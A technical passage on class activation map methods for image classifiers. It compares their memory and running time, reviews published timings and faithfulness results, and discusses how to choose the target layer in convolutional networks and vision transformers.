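Grad-CAM's extra memory comes from the backward pass. During a forward pass alone, a program can discard a layer's output as soon as the next layers have used it. To compute gradients, it must keep the activations between the target layer and the class score. Some software keeps them for the whole network. The outputs of ResNet-50's 16 blocks then take about 22 MB per image, and the layers inside the blocks add to that. The network's 25.6 million learned weights take another 102 MB. A modern graphics card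 has ample memory for both when processing one image at a time, but the activations take more memory with every image added to a batch.

### What common software reuses

In an older copy of its Ablation-CAM code, the pytorch-grad-cam library saves the target layer's output but reruns the layers before it for every channel, although the method could skip those too. The computation saved therefore depends on how much of the network the user names as the target. If the target is the whole convolutional part of a VGG network, the program skips nearly all the convolutions. With the usual target for ResNet-50, the last block of layer4, it skips one of the 16 blocks and reruns the other 15.

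That code processes 32 channels at a time by default. A companion file, *ablation layer*, copies the saved activations once per channel in the batch and deletes a different channel in each copy. It sets the deleted channel to zero if the lowest activation is zero, and otherwise to a very large negative number. A comment in the code describes using the negative number as a departure from the published method. On networks whose activations can be negative, the library's heatmap may therefore differ from Desai and Ramaswamy's. An experimental setting saves time by deleting only some of the channels.

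Jacob Gildenblat and contributors explain in *Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch*, the library's package page, that users can change the batch size for Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. One of the library's two smoothing options multiplies the running time by six because it repeats the calculation on flipped and brightened versions of the image. Grad-CAM is still quick with this option, but Score-CAM at ResNet-50's last stage needs 12,294 passes instead of 2,049.

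Captum, another explanation library for PyTorch, also lets users trade memory for time. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists one forward and one backward pass per image for Grad-CAM, and one altered sample per feature for ablation. Memory use grows with the number of altered samples evaluated together. The matrix lists layer ablation in the same row as image ablation and counts every sample as a pass through the model, so it does not indicate any saving from reusing computation. To get Ablation-CAM's weights, a user must supply a mask that groups the 49 cells of each channel into one feature. Without this mask, deleting the cells one at a time would take 2,048 × 49 = 100,352 samples.

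### Measured times

In *Fusion-CAM*, Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on ResNet-50 with 224 by 224 pixel images and an NVIDIA 1080 Ti card, but they did not give a batch size. In *CF-CAM*, He, Pan and Yao (2025) adapted a ResNet-50 to detect tuberculosis in chest X-rays and ran it on a newer card, the RTX 3090, with a batch size of one and the last convolutional layer as the target.

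| Method | Seconds per ImageNet photograph, 1080 Ti | Seconds per X-ray, RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.028 | not tested |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.046 | 0.014 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.027 | not tested |
| Group-CAM | 0.498 | not tested |
| Ablation-CAM | not tested | 8.783 |
| Score-CAM | 4.036 | 9.277 |

Score-CAM took 144 times as long as Grad-CAM on the older card, far less than the ratio of passes would suggest. Each masked image took about 2 milliseconds, while Grad-CAM's one forward and one backward pass took 28. Batching probably explains this, since processing a single image leaves much of a card's capacity idle. On the newer card, Score-CAM took 681 times as long as Grad-CAM++ and more than twice as long as on the older card. This may be because the newer card processed the masked copies one at a time, if the batch size of one also applied to them.

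Ablation-CAM took 8.783 seconds in the X-ray test, 95 per cent as long as Score-CAM. At that layer it could have skipped nearly the whole network, so a time this close to Score-CAM's almost certainly means that the software reran the network for every channel. The method itself does not require that much time.

Feng, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Cluster-CAM*, found a wider gap between the two methods on an RTX 3070. Ablation-CAM took 28 times as long as Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM took 60 times. Both needed 256 forward passes. AlexNet, one of the paper's two networks, has 256 channels in its last convolutional layer, so these ratios probably don't describe ResNet-50.

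Timings also vary for reasons unrelated to the number of passes. Dekdegue and colleagues resized every image to the same dimensions, yet Score-CAM took about 4 seconds per image on four of their six image collections and only about 2 seconds on the other two. CF-CAM, the method proposed by He, Pan and Yao, needs just one forward and one backward pass, but it took 0.712 seconds because it also clusters the channels. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) explained 700 pairs of face photographs in sequence with a 101-layer network. Grad-CAM took 0.52 seconds per pair, and a method with 500 random masks took 10.6 seconds, only about 20 times as long. A twofold difference between papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is faster, but a hundredfold difference within one paper is good evidence.

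None of these papers measured the peak memory of Score-CAM or Ablation-CAM, so readers have to estimate it from the arithmetic above. The next study measured memory for several faster methods.

### Replacing a slow heatmap in prostate cancer detection

Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, set out to generate heatmaps faster for a system that detects prostate cancer in digitised tissue slides. The system used occlusion, which covers one region of the image after another and records how the model's confidence changes. Pathologists could interpret the maps, but generating them took 30 to 90 minutes per slide. This slowed the developers, who relied on pathologists' comments between versions of the model.

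A slide measures 105,185 by 221,772 pixels, so the system divides it at reduced magnification into overlapping tiles of 512 by 512 pixels. The classifier consists of the convolutional part of VGG-16, global max pooling, which keeps the largest activation of each feature map, and one linear layer. It predicts whether the centre of a tile contains cancer. It correctly classified all 87 slides in the test set, which came from 10 patients.

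Krebs and colleagues looked for methods that could be fast on this network and that the system's developers hadn't tried before. They chose the original CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM and Composite-LRP, which passes the class score back through the layers to the pixels by fixed rules. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM were not among the candidates. The comparison had four numerical criteria:

- **Computation:** time per tile and per slide, and graphics card memory.
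- **Faithfulness:** how far the model's score fell after the removal of the 10 to 50 per cent of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest.
- **Localization:** the share of the heatmap's total brightness that fell inside the areas a pathologist had marked as cancerous.
- **Usefulness:** the same measure, but with the old occlusion maps in place of the pathologist's marks.

For the first criterion, the researchers ran each method on one slide of 1,499 tiles, using an NVIDIA A40 card with 48 GB of memory, and recorded memory use every half second.

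| Method | Time per tile | Time per slide | Memory on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CAM | 0.04 s | 0.99 min | 1,084 MB |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.08 s | 2.19 min | 1,578 MB |
| HiResCAM | 0.08 s | 2.20 min | 1,578 MB |
| Composite-LRP | 0.11 s | 2.98 min | 2,476 MB |
| Occlusion | 1.06 s | 26.87 min | 36,308 MB |

HiResCAM was 12 times as fast as occlusion and used a twenty-third of the memory. An A40 GPU could hold about 30 HiResCAM processes but only one occlusion process. The original CAM took half as long as the two gradient-based methods, which is consistent with it not needing a backward pass. The software may also have contributed, because the original CAM was run with TorchCAM and the other two with pytorch-grad-cam.

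The three CAM methods were faster than occlusion and Composite-LRP and also clearly beat them on faithfulness, although HiResCAM fell behind the other two CAM methods when more pixels were missing. Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM agreed best with the pathologist's marks. The original CAM spread over more of each tile and matched Grad-CAM++ only when the comparison was limited to the brightest areas. HiResCAM's maps also closely resembled the occlusion maps, but this is weak evidence of quality because occlusion did poorly on faithfulness.

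Krebs and colleagues then gave a pathologist, Rudolf Nenutil, the 87 slides with maps from the original CAM and HiResCAM. They chose the original CAM over Grad-CAM++ because it was faster, gave similar results and showed evidence against cancer. They withheld the occlusion maps to avoid influencing Nenutil's opinion. Nenutil concluded that both methods found tissue patterns that indicate cancer and that the original CAM also found patterns of healthy tissue. The original CAM responded more to densely packed nuclei. HiResCAM responded more to single chains of nuclei and to large nuclei with a pale halo, which led to "much more false positive labels".

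The pooling step probably explains the difference. Only the largest activation in each feature map reaches the score, so only that cell has a gradient. HiResCAM keeps only that cell, which favours small, isolated structures. The original CAM applies the channel's weight to the whole map, so it also brightens cells that had no effect on the score.

The team chose HiResCAM despite the false positives, citing both the numerical results and the pathologist's assessment. The team's own implementation explained all 87 slides in 2 hours instead of 3.3 days. This 40-fold speedup is larger than the 12-fold speedup on the test slide, so some of it must come from the new implementation or from other differences between the runs. The evidence on speed is strong for this system, but only one pathologist judged its usefulness, and that pathologist had also co-written the paper on the original system.

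### Cheaper gradient-free methods

Several methods still test the network on altered inputs or activations but run fewer tests. *Group-CAM* (Zhang, Rao and Yang, 2021) combines feature maps into groups and makes one mask per group. Dekdegue and colleagues measured 0.498 seconds for Group-CAM and 4.036 seconds for Score-CAM. However, all maps in a group share one test, whether or not they respond to the same thing. Feng and colleagues criticise Group-CAM for forming its groups without regard to content, although Dekdegue and colleagues describe the grouped maps as similar.

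The effect of grouping varies with the network. On ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's confidence fell by an average of 19.3 per cent when its input was limited to the regions Group-CAM highlighted, and by 20.1 per cent with Score-CAM. On MobileNet, a much smaller network, the average drop was 46.0 per cent with Group-CAM, 31.0 per cent with Score-CAM and 48.0 per cent with Grad-CAM, so grouping removed nearly all of Score-CAM's advantage over Grad-CAM on this measure.

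Cluster-CAM groups similar feature maps and averages each cluster to make a mask. With six clusters it needs six masked images, and it ran 12 times as fast as Score-CAM. It then builds the heatmap by subtracting the cluster with the lowest class score from the one with the highest. The user must choose the number of clusters and how to weight these two. Feng and colleagues found that the heatmaps were sensitive to the number of clusters. On AlexNet, too many or too few often produced confused heatmaps, but two worked best for a photograph of a beer. A heatmap's appearance is not evidence if the user can adjust these settings until it looks right.

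As Eshghi and colleagues describe it, Ablation-CAM++ deletes groups of feature maps instead of single ones and repeatedly divides the groups into smaller ones. If a group contains one map that raises the score and another that lowers it, their effects can cancel, and the test may miss both. gScoreCAM, which explains the image-and-text model CLIP, uses gradients to select the most promising channels and runs Score-CAM's test only on those. It is about eight times as fast as Score-CAM on CLIP. However, a channel whose gradient has saturated may not be selected, so gScoreCAM loses some of the protection against saturation that Score-CAM gets by avoiding gradients.

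Recipro-CAM tests grid cells instead of channels. *Overview of Class Activation Maps for Visualization Explainability* (2023) explains that the method keeps the activations in one cell, blanks the others and runs the rest of the network. The resulting class score becomes that cell's value in the heatmap. The last stage of ResNet-50 has 49 cells, so the method needs 49 very short runs instead of 2,048 full ones. Its designers reported that it was about 148 times as fast as Score-CAM.

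OpenVINO, Intel's software for running trained models, uses Recipro-CAM by default for convolutional networks. According to its documentation, the method usually adds less computation than one forward pass. Recipro-CAM also suits such software because it needs no gradients, which programs built only to run trained models often can't compute.

Recipro-CAM misses any evidence that depends on several places at once, because it passes only one cell at a time to the later layers. Nothing is lost at ResNet-50's last stage, where the class score is a sum over cells. With every other cell blank, the score is the cell's value in the original CAM divided by 49, plus a constant. After rescaling, the basic form of Recipro-CAM therefore gives the same picture there as the original CAM. Recipro-CAM needs much more computation at earlier layers, where the grids are finer. At the first stage it must test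 56 × 56 = 3,136 cells, which takes the equivalent of about 2,550 full passes, estimating a sixteenth of a pass per block. Score-CAM needs only 257 full passes at that layer.

### One image, a live service and 50,000 images

Four seconds may be acceptable for a single image, especially if a hospital computes the heatmap before the radiologist opens the X-ray. Score-CAM need not take longer to compare several classes. Its masks do not depend on the class, and the classifier scores every class for each masked image, so one set of 2,048 passes is enough for all the maps if the software keeps the scores.

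Suppose a live service classifies 10 images per second and shows a heatmap with each. At the speeds that Dekdegue and colleagues measured, Grad-CAM needs 10 × 0.028 = 0.28 seconds of computation per second, about a quarter of one card's capacity. Score-CAM needs 10 × 4.036 = 40.36 seconds, or at least 41 cards. Group-CAM would need five cards running at full capacity. If users open the heatmap for only one image in 100, Score-CAM needs only about 0.4 of one card's capacity, but each of those users still waits about four seconds.

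ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, a realistic size for a test of a whole system. The times on one card are:

| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 1080 Ti | 50,000 × 0.028 s | 23 minutes |
| Group-CAM, 1080 Ti | 50,000 × 0.498 s | 6.9 hours |
| Score-CAM, 1080 Ti | 50,000 × 4.036 s | 2.3 days |
| Ablation-CAM, RTX 3090 | 50,000 × 8.783 s | 5.1 days |

Eight cards would finish the Score-CAM run in 7 hours, and one card would process a random sample of 1,000 images in 67 minutes. Comparing all four stages of ResNet-50 takes 3,840 masked images per photograph instead of 2,048, which extends the full run to about 4.4 days on one card. The five-day Ablation-CAM run is unnecessary at the last stage, because a program can calculate the weights there from one forward pass per image.

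Saving the heatmaps before the software enlarges them takes about a thousandth of the space. At 32-bit precision, 50,000 heatmaps take 10 GB at 224 by 224 pixels, but 9.8 MB as the original grids of 7 by 7 cells. The software can enlarge a saved grid whenever someone wants to look at it.

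## Experiments that vary the target layer

The convention of using the last convolutional layer goes back to the original CAM, which works only there. Grad-CAM works at any convolutional layer, but its designers, Selvaraju and colleagues, expected the last one to best combine information about class and position. To check this, they made maps for the class "tiger cat" at successive convolutional layers of AlexNet and VGG-16. The deepest layer usually gave the best-looking map, and the maps became worse at locating the cat as the layers got shallower.

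In a ResNet with 200 layers, neighbouring blocks gave similar maps, but the maps changed more wherever the network shrinks its grid. Maps from every block in the last stage located the cat and the dog correctly, while in the earlier stages Grad-CAM failed to find the right animal. Selvaraju and colleagues saw the same pattern in ResNets with 18 and 50 layers. For ResNet-50, this suggests that the choice among the three blocks of layer4 matters little, while moving to layer3 matters a great deal. The evidence is pictures of a few animals, without scores.

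Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid, made a heatmap for one of the classes and measured what fraction of its positive total fell in the correct quarter. A uniform heatmap scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. On seven convolutional networks, Grad-CAM and Ablation-CAM located the photograph poorly at every depth except near the final layer. When the researchers applied these methods to VGG-19's input pixels, the heatmaps showed edges in all four photographs, and the median score fell below 0.25.

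### Why shallow layers give poor maps

A cell in a shallow layer covers too little of the image to recognise an object. At the end of ResNet-50's layer1, a cell has a theoretical receptive field of 35 by 35 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image. That is enough to detect a whisker or a patch of fur, but a feature map that responds to these will also respond to a wire fence or a carpet.

Most CAM methods then multiply the whole map by one weight. Suppose a feature map in layer1 responds to thin lines, and 100 of its 3,136 cells lie on a cat's whiskers. If the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weight is 100/3,136, or about 0.03. Every thin line in the image gets this weight, so the fence is as bright as the whiskers. Using one weight per map does less harm in the last layer, because a feature map that responds to cats' faces is mostly dark away from the cat.

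Gradients also become less reliable as they pass back through many layers. In deep networks they can differ sharply between neighbouring cells, a problem called shattered gradients. Grad-CAM's averaging smooths out some of this noise but discards the information about position. A method that keeps a separate gradient for each cell preserves both the position information and the noise.

### Methods for shallower layers

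LayerCAM, introduced in 2021, gives each cell its own weight. Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, describe this weight as the gradient with negative values set to zero:

heatmapᵢ = ReLU( Σₖ ReLU(∂y/∂Aₖᵢ) × Aₖᵢ )

This is HiResCAM's formula with an extra ReLU on the gradients. In the example above, LayerCAM would brighten the whiskers and leave the fence dark. However, the extra ReLU means that LayerCAM can highlight a place that gave the class no net support. Suppose two channels both have an activation of 2 in the same cell, with gradients of 1 and −1. Their contributions cancel in HiResCAM, which gives the cell a value of 0, but LayerCAM ignores the negative gradient and gives it 2.

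Relevance-CAM addresses the noise in the gradients by setting the channel weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of rules for passing the class score back through the network. *Rethinking Class Activation Maps for Segmentation* (2023) says that Relevance-CAM eases the problem of shattered gradients in shallow layers, and that both Relevance-CAM and LayerCAM found class information in those layers, along with more noise. Relevance-CAM still uses one weight per channel, so it can't separate the whiskers from the fence if they activate the same feature map.

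Qiu and colleagues avoid weighting the shallow maps at all. Their method, FG-CAM, starts at the last convolutional layer and works backwards:

1. Multiply each of the last layer's feature maps by its weight from Grad-CAM, Score-CAM or a similar method, but do not add the maps together yet.
2. Divide each cell's value among the cells of the previous layer that produced it, in proportion to their positive contributions.
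3. Repeat this layer by layer until the grid is fine enough, then add up the channels and apply ReLU.

Suppose a cell has a value of 6 and receives input from three earlier cells, with activations of 1, 2 and 4 and connection weights of 2, 2 and −1. Their contributions are 2, 4 and −4. FG-CAM ignores the negative contribution and divides the 6 among the three cells as 2, 4 and 0.

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16. For each heatmap, they kept the highest-ranked half of the pixels, blurred the rest and measured the relative drop in the network's confidence. A smaller drop is better.

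| Method | 14 × 14 grid | 28 × 28 grid | 56 × 56 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 44.5% | 72.9% | 83.8% |
| Score-CAM | 32.6% | 51.2% | 57.1% |
| LayerCAM | 24.3% | 27.3% | 30.8% |
| FG-CAM with Score-CAM weights | 21.1% | 22.6% | 23.5% |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 18.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% |

Grad-CAM performs too poorly at the finest grid to be useful there. Score-CAM also deteriorates, although it uses no gradients, which suggests that using a single weight per channel is one cause. LayerCAM deteriorates much less. The comparison omits the usual 7 by 7 map, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether any finer map improves on the standard choice.

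FG-CAM's nearly constant results also need careful interpretation. It uses one of the LRP rules that Rao and colleagues examined. When they added a layer to a network without changing any of its outputs, the rule moved almost all the relevance to parts of the image that had no connection to the class score. They also attributed the rule's good scores at shallow layers to its neglect of negative contributions, which makes the result depend largely on the final-layer map. FG-CAM's results may therefore stay nearly constant partly because the final-layer map is good, even if the method does not trace the evidence back to the right pixels.

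Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, use shallow layers only to sharpen the last-layer map. They enlarge the coarse map to the next finer grid and multiply it by that layer's own class activation map, after dividing each value of the finer map by the average of its neighbourhood. For example, suppose a coarse cell has a value of 0.5 and covers four finer cells with values of 8, 0, 4 and 4. Their average is 4, so the division gives 2, 0, 1 and 1, and the multiplication gives 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The average of the four is still 0.5. The deep layer thus decides how much heat a region gets, and the shallow layer decides where in the region it goes. (The real method interpolates between coarse cells, so the averages match only roughly.)

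Poly-CAM uses no gradients. Like Score-CAM, it gets its weights by masking the image with each feature map, but it repeats this at every layer where the feature maps change size, so it is even slower than Score-CAM. Englebert and colleagues report that Poly-CAM locates class-specific features more precisely than earlier methods and is competitive with them in tests that insert or delete pixels.

They also give an example in which fine detail would matter. A network trained to find fractures in X-rays relied on the plaster cast instead of the break. A cast surrounds the broken bone, so a coarse bright patch over the arm would not show which of the two the network used.

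### RefineCAM

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, combine layers by plain multiplication. Their method, RefineCAM, works with any CAM method. It makes a map at the chosen layer l and at every deeper layer on a list, enlarges all of them to the size of the image and multiplies them pixel by pixel:

refined map at layer l = Π Lₘ, for all listed layers m from l to the deepest

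Here Lₘ is the map from layer m, scaled from 0 to 1, and Π means that the maps are multiplied together. Suppose a pixel on a cat's ear has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 in four successive maps, which gives a product of 0.65. A pixel on the fence with values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 gets 0.01. The fence disappears because the deeper maps had low values there, while the fine outline of the ear remains.

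Domeniconi and colleagues tested RefineCAM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the maps with ARCC, which combines a pixel-removal test with measures of the map's compactness and consistency. Higher scores are better. Of the four networks, two are conventional convolutional networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny is a newer convolutional design, and Swin-Tiny is a vision transformer. Each entry lists the original map's score, then the score with RefineCAM.

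| Original method | VGG-11 | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | .22 → .27 | .37 → .51 | .47 → .65 | .15 → .07 |
| LayerCAM | .28 → .29 | .52 → .55 | .58 → .64 | .30 → .27 |
| Score-CAM | .24 → .29 | .37 → .54 | .34 → .35 | .41 → .50 |
| ShapleyCAM | .44 → .49 | .42 → .57 | .42 → .48 | .28 → .09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | .42 → .37 | .51 → .44 | .39 → .36 | .28 → .19 |

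RefineCAM raised 13 of the 20 scores. It lowered all four for Guided Grad-CAM, which already multiplies Grad-CAM's map by a picture of pixel-level gradients. On Swin-Tiny, it raised only Score-CAM's score. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that multiplication can't restore a region that the original maps missed. If even one deep map is dark over the object, the combined map will be dark there too, which may have happened on Swin-Tiny.

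All the original maps in the table come from the shallowest stage, where CAM methods perform worst. The gain from .37 to .51 on ResNet-18 therefore shows that deeper layers can improve a shallow Grad-CAM++ map, but not that the refined map beats the last-layer map most people would otherwise use.

ARCC may also favour multiplication. Domeniconi and colleagues tried replacing the product of the n maps with its n-th root, the geometric mean, and the score for Grad-CAM++ fell from .63 to .57, averaged over the four networks on a sample of 100 photographs. Taking a root doesn't change the order of the pixels, and the pixel-removal part of ARCC depends only on that order, so the product's advantage must come from the other two parts. The product is a more compact map than the geometric mean because multiplying by numbers below 1 darkens everything except the brightest areas.

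### Comparing methods at the same layer

Published comparisons of explanation methods often vary both the method and the part of the network being explained. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part after the last convolutional layer, while many other gradient methods explain the whole network, back to the pixels. Explaining only the last few layers is much easier. Rao, Böhle and Schiele made this point in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) and proposed applying every method at the same layers. Their 2023 paper extended the comparison to more networks and to the full range of depths.

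The experiments included two methods with a reputation for noisy heatmaps. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel by its gradient, and Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Both methods highlighted areas across all four photographs in the grid when applied to the pixels, but located the correct photograph about as well as Grad-CAM when applied to the final feature maps. The choice of layer therefore accounted for nearly all of the apparent gap between these methods and Grad-CAM.

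On ResNet-152, which ends the same way as ResNet-50, this result follows from the arithmetic, because gradient times activation gives Grad-CAM's map and Integrated Gradients reduces to the same product if the path starts at zero. VGG-19 is more informative because its fully connected layers allow the methods to differ.

Other methods still differed when compared at the same layer. On VGG-19's final layer, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM improved but still located the photograph poorly for around half of the images, and the plain gradient stayed noisy. The choice of layer therefore explains almost all of some published differences but only part of others. Rao and colleagues give no overall percentage.

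In another experiment, they found a difference between methods that remains whichever layer is chosen. They placed photographs of the same class in two corners of the grid and cut every connection between one of them and the class score. At the final layer, Grad-CAM and the other methods with one weight per channel highlighted both photographs, while LayerCAM, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients highlighted only the connected one. An engineer who needs to know which of two similar objects the network used should therefore change the method rather than the layer.

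Some of the last layer's advantage may come from its coarse grid. Rao and colleagues blurred input-level Integrated Gradients maps for VGG-19. This raised the rank correlation between their localization scores and those of last-layer Grad-CAM from 0.30 to 0.78, so the two methods then did well and badly on much the same images. How much smoothing helps a shallow map depends on how the network was built. On ResNet-152 the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.48. Blurring Input × Gradient maps helped on VGG-19 but made little difference on networks with batch normalization, which recentres the activations around zero between layers.

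Rao and colleagues describe the choice of layer as a trade-off. A map made near the input accounts for more of the network's computation but often locates objects poorly and is hard to read. A last-layer map is clearer but accounts for only a small part of the computation. For ResNet-50, it does not show how 49 convolutional layers turned the pixels into the 49 cells of the last layer's grid.

### Two candidates for the last layer of DenseNet-201

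"The last convolutional layer" can also be ambiguous. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, tested whether heatmaps change with the class they are meant to explain. For each correctly classified photograph, they made one map for the network's first choice of class and one for its second, then compared the brightest 5 per cent of pixels in the two. A method passed if the median overlap was statistically significantly below 50 per cent.

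On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM failed because their maps for the two classes overlapped too much. On DenseNet-201, all six methods passed when the target was the final convolution, but only Score-CAM and the paper's own method, CASE, passed when the target was norm5, the normalization layer that follows it. CASE removes the part of a class's gradient that is shared with the classes the network most often confuses it with.

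Williamson and colleagues counted a channel as active if its average exceeded a small threshold. They found fewer than 20 active channels per class at the final convolution and around 1,050 at norm5. They conclude that the final convolution gives better explanations because its few active channels are specific to the class.

DenseNet's structure suggests a less favourable reading. Each layer adds 32 feature maps to those it receives and passes them all on. The final convolution therefore produces only 32 of the 1,920 maps that pass through norm5 to the classifier. Fewer than 20 active channels is not especially sparse for a layer with 32. A heatmap from that layer also leaves out the other 1,888 maps, which carry most of the information that reaches the classifier. The heatmap may differ between classes because it shows a small and unusual part of the evidence.

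Williamson and colleagues repeated the class test at norm5 but did not report a faithfulness test there, so their results can't show which of the two layers gives the more faithful map. The results do show that moving the target layer one step along the network can reverse the outcome of a test. For DenseNet-161, a close relative, the pytorch-grad-cam guide recommends the end of the feature extractor, which is the normalization layer. Anyone who reports a result for "the last layer" of such a network should give the layer's exact name.

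### Vision transformers

A vision transformer represents an image as tokens, which are lists of numbers, rather than as feature maps in the usual sense. A common version, ViT-B/16, divides the image into 196 patches and represents each with a token of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The tokens then pass through 12 blocks. In each block, an attention step combines information across tokens, and a second step processes each token separately.

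To make a class activation map, software drops the class token and arranges the patch tokens in a 14-by-14 grid. Each of the 768 positions in a token's vector then serves as a channel. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) treats the output of a transformer block this way and describes this as common practice.

In many vision transformers, Grad-CAM produces a blank heatmap when the target layer is the output of the last block, even though that layer seems like the natural counterpart of the last convolutional layer. The classifier in these models reads only the class token, so the patch tokens can't affect the class score after the last attention step. The gradient of the score with respect to every patch token is therefore zero, which makes Grad-CAM's weights zero too.

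A gradient-free method such as Score-CAM hides this mistake because it would still produce a heatmap from the last block's patch tokens. The heatmap might look convincing even though the classifier never used those tokens. An engineer who gets a blank map from Grad-CAM can at least tell that the layer is wrong.

The pytorch-grad-cam guide recommends the first normalization step inside the last block. It comes just before the final attention step, where the class token takes in information from the patches for the last time, so the gradients there are not zero. Some transformers, including Swin-Tiny, average the patch tokens instead of reading a class token, so the output of their last block affects the score and an engineer can use it as the target layer.

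Among vision transformers, ViT-B/16 has a 14 by 14 grid in all 12 blocks, so an earlier block does not give a finer map, whereas Swin-Tiny shrinks its grid in stages, as ResNet-50 does. In both transformers, attention can carry information across the image, so a token in a late block may hold evidence from a distant patch. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) take patch tokens from an intermediate layer in *ConEx* to balance spatial detail and meaning. They use these tokens to represent concepts such as "yellow beak" but do not make heatmaps for transformers, because they consider the link between token and place too weak.

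There is less measured evidence on the best layer for vision transformers than for convolutional networks. Rao and colleagues left them for later work, and the RefineCAM scores for Swin-Tiny compare a shallow map with a product of several maps rather than comparing single layers. An engineer can rule out a layer by tracing which tokens reach the classifier, but has to test the remaining layers on the specific network.

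### Averaging, selecting and adjusting layers

The simplest way to avoid choosing a single layer is to average the maps from several. The pytorch-grad-cam library rescales each map to its own maximum before averaging, so a layer with weak evidence counts as much as one with strong evidence. Averaging also keeps pixels that RefineCAM's product would suppress. The fence pixel with values of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 gets an average of 0.45, which is bright enough to mislead. But if part of the cat has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the product is 0. Averaging therefore suits a reader who must not miss anything, while the product is better for one who wants few false highlights. Eshghi and colleagues warn that finer maps can amplify noise if they are only loosely tied to the class, which is a risk when the average includes many shallow layers.

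Software can also select a layer automatically. Kuroki and Yamasaki train an extra branch on a classifier to score concepts such as colours, materials and parts of objects. For each concept, they make a map at every layer. To find the layer that matters most, they replace each layer's 20 most important channels, one by one, with the layer's average and record how far the concept's score falls. They use the map from the layer with the largest overall fall. The method can therefore use a shallow layer for a colour and a deep one for an object.

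The choice of 20 channels may affect the outcome, since 20 is 8 per cent of the channels in ResNet-50's first stage and 1 per cent of those in its last. Kuroki and Yamasaki's whole method outperformed other ways of locating concepts on average, but that comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the layer selection. SSG-CAM is another attempt to automate the choice of layer.

CAManim, a visualization tool, animates the maps from all layers of a network in order. The animation could help an engineer find the stage at which the heat settles on an object, but it is easy to misread. Each map shows how one layer's activations relate to the final class score, so heat that fades between frames does not mean that the network considered a region and rejected it. The fading may come from the coarser grid or from noisier gradients in the earlier frames.

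A viewer could also let readers mix the layers, with one slider for each. The maps would take little storage, since the grids from ResNet-50's four stages contain 3,136 + 784 + 196 + 49 = 4,165 numbers, or about 17 kB per image and class at 32-bit precision. An engineer could use the sliders to check whether a bright patch depends on one layer. The sliders are riskier for a doctor, because someone who expects to see a lesion can move them until the heat covers it. A fixed default setting, shown first and saved with the case, would at least let others see what the reader changed.

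### Choosing a layer on held-out images

Because the best layer depends on the network and the method, a team should choose it by experiment, on images that the network did not see in training:

1. **Decide what the map must distinguish.** To tell a plaster cast from a fracture, or to follow the edge of a mole, a reader needs a finer grid than to check that a classifier used the animal and not the background.
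2. **List the candidates.** The last layer before each change of grid size is a sensible start, since neighbouring layers within a stage tend to give similar maps. Include the usual last layer, so that any gain is a gain over normal practice.
3. **Remove layers that bypass the evidence.** Check that the patch tokens or feature maps can still affect the class score, and that the layer carries all the information the classifier receives and not a small part of it.
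4. **Make the maps under identical conditions.** Use the same method, class and images for each layer. Include wrong predictions, rare classes and every hospital or camera that supplies images.
5. **Score the maps for faithfulness and for differences between classes.** Overlap with marked objects is a poor criterion here, because it does not measure faithfulness.
6. **Compare the layers image by image.** Set the smallest difference that would matter in advance, and keep the usual layer if no other beats it by that much.
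7. **Confirm the choice on a second set of images.** The winner among several layers has usually had some luck, so its score on the first set is too high.

The sample must be large enough to distinguish the candidate layers. ARCC scores in the RefineCAM test had a standard deviation of about 0.3 across photographs. If the difference between two layers varies as much, the margin of error for the average difference is about ±0.06 with 100 images and ±0.02 with 1,000. A sample of 100 could therefore detect a gain like the one from 0.37 to 0.51, but not one from 0.52 to 0.55.

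This procedure finds the layer with the best average score, which may still be a poor choice for a particular image. Choosing the best-scoring layer separately for each image would not solve this, because some layers would score best by chance and readers could no longer compare cases. The result also holds only for the network and images tested. A team that retrains the classifier or installs it in a hospital with different scanners has to repeat the comparison.

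Held-out images also cannot settle a conflict between criteria. On DenseNet-201, the final convolution does better on a test of class differences, while norm5 better meets a requirement to include all the evidence. The team has to decide which property its readers need more, and only a study with those readers can show whether the chosen map improves their decisions.

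## Tests of whether the maps reflect the model

To compare the faithfulness of layers or methods, a team needs a score, but nobody has a record of which pixels a trained network used. Most tests alter the image and measure how the network's confidence changes. Researchers also randomise the network's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, or build images and networks for which they already know which pixels matter.

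### Deletion and insertion

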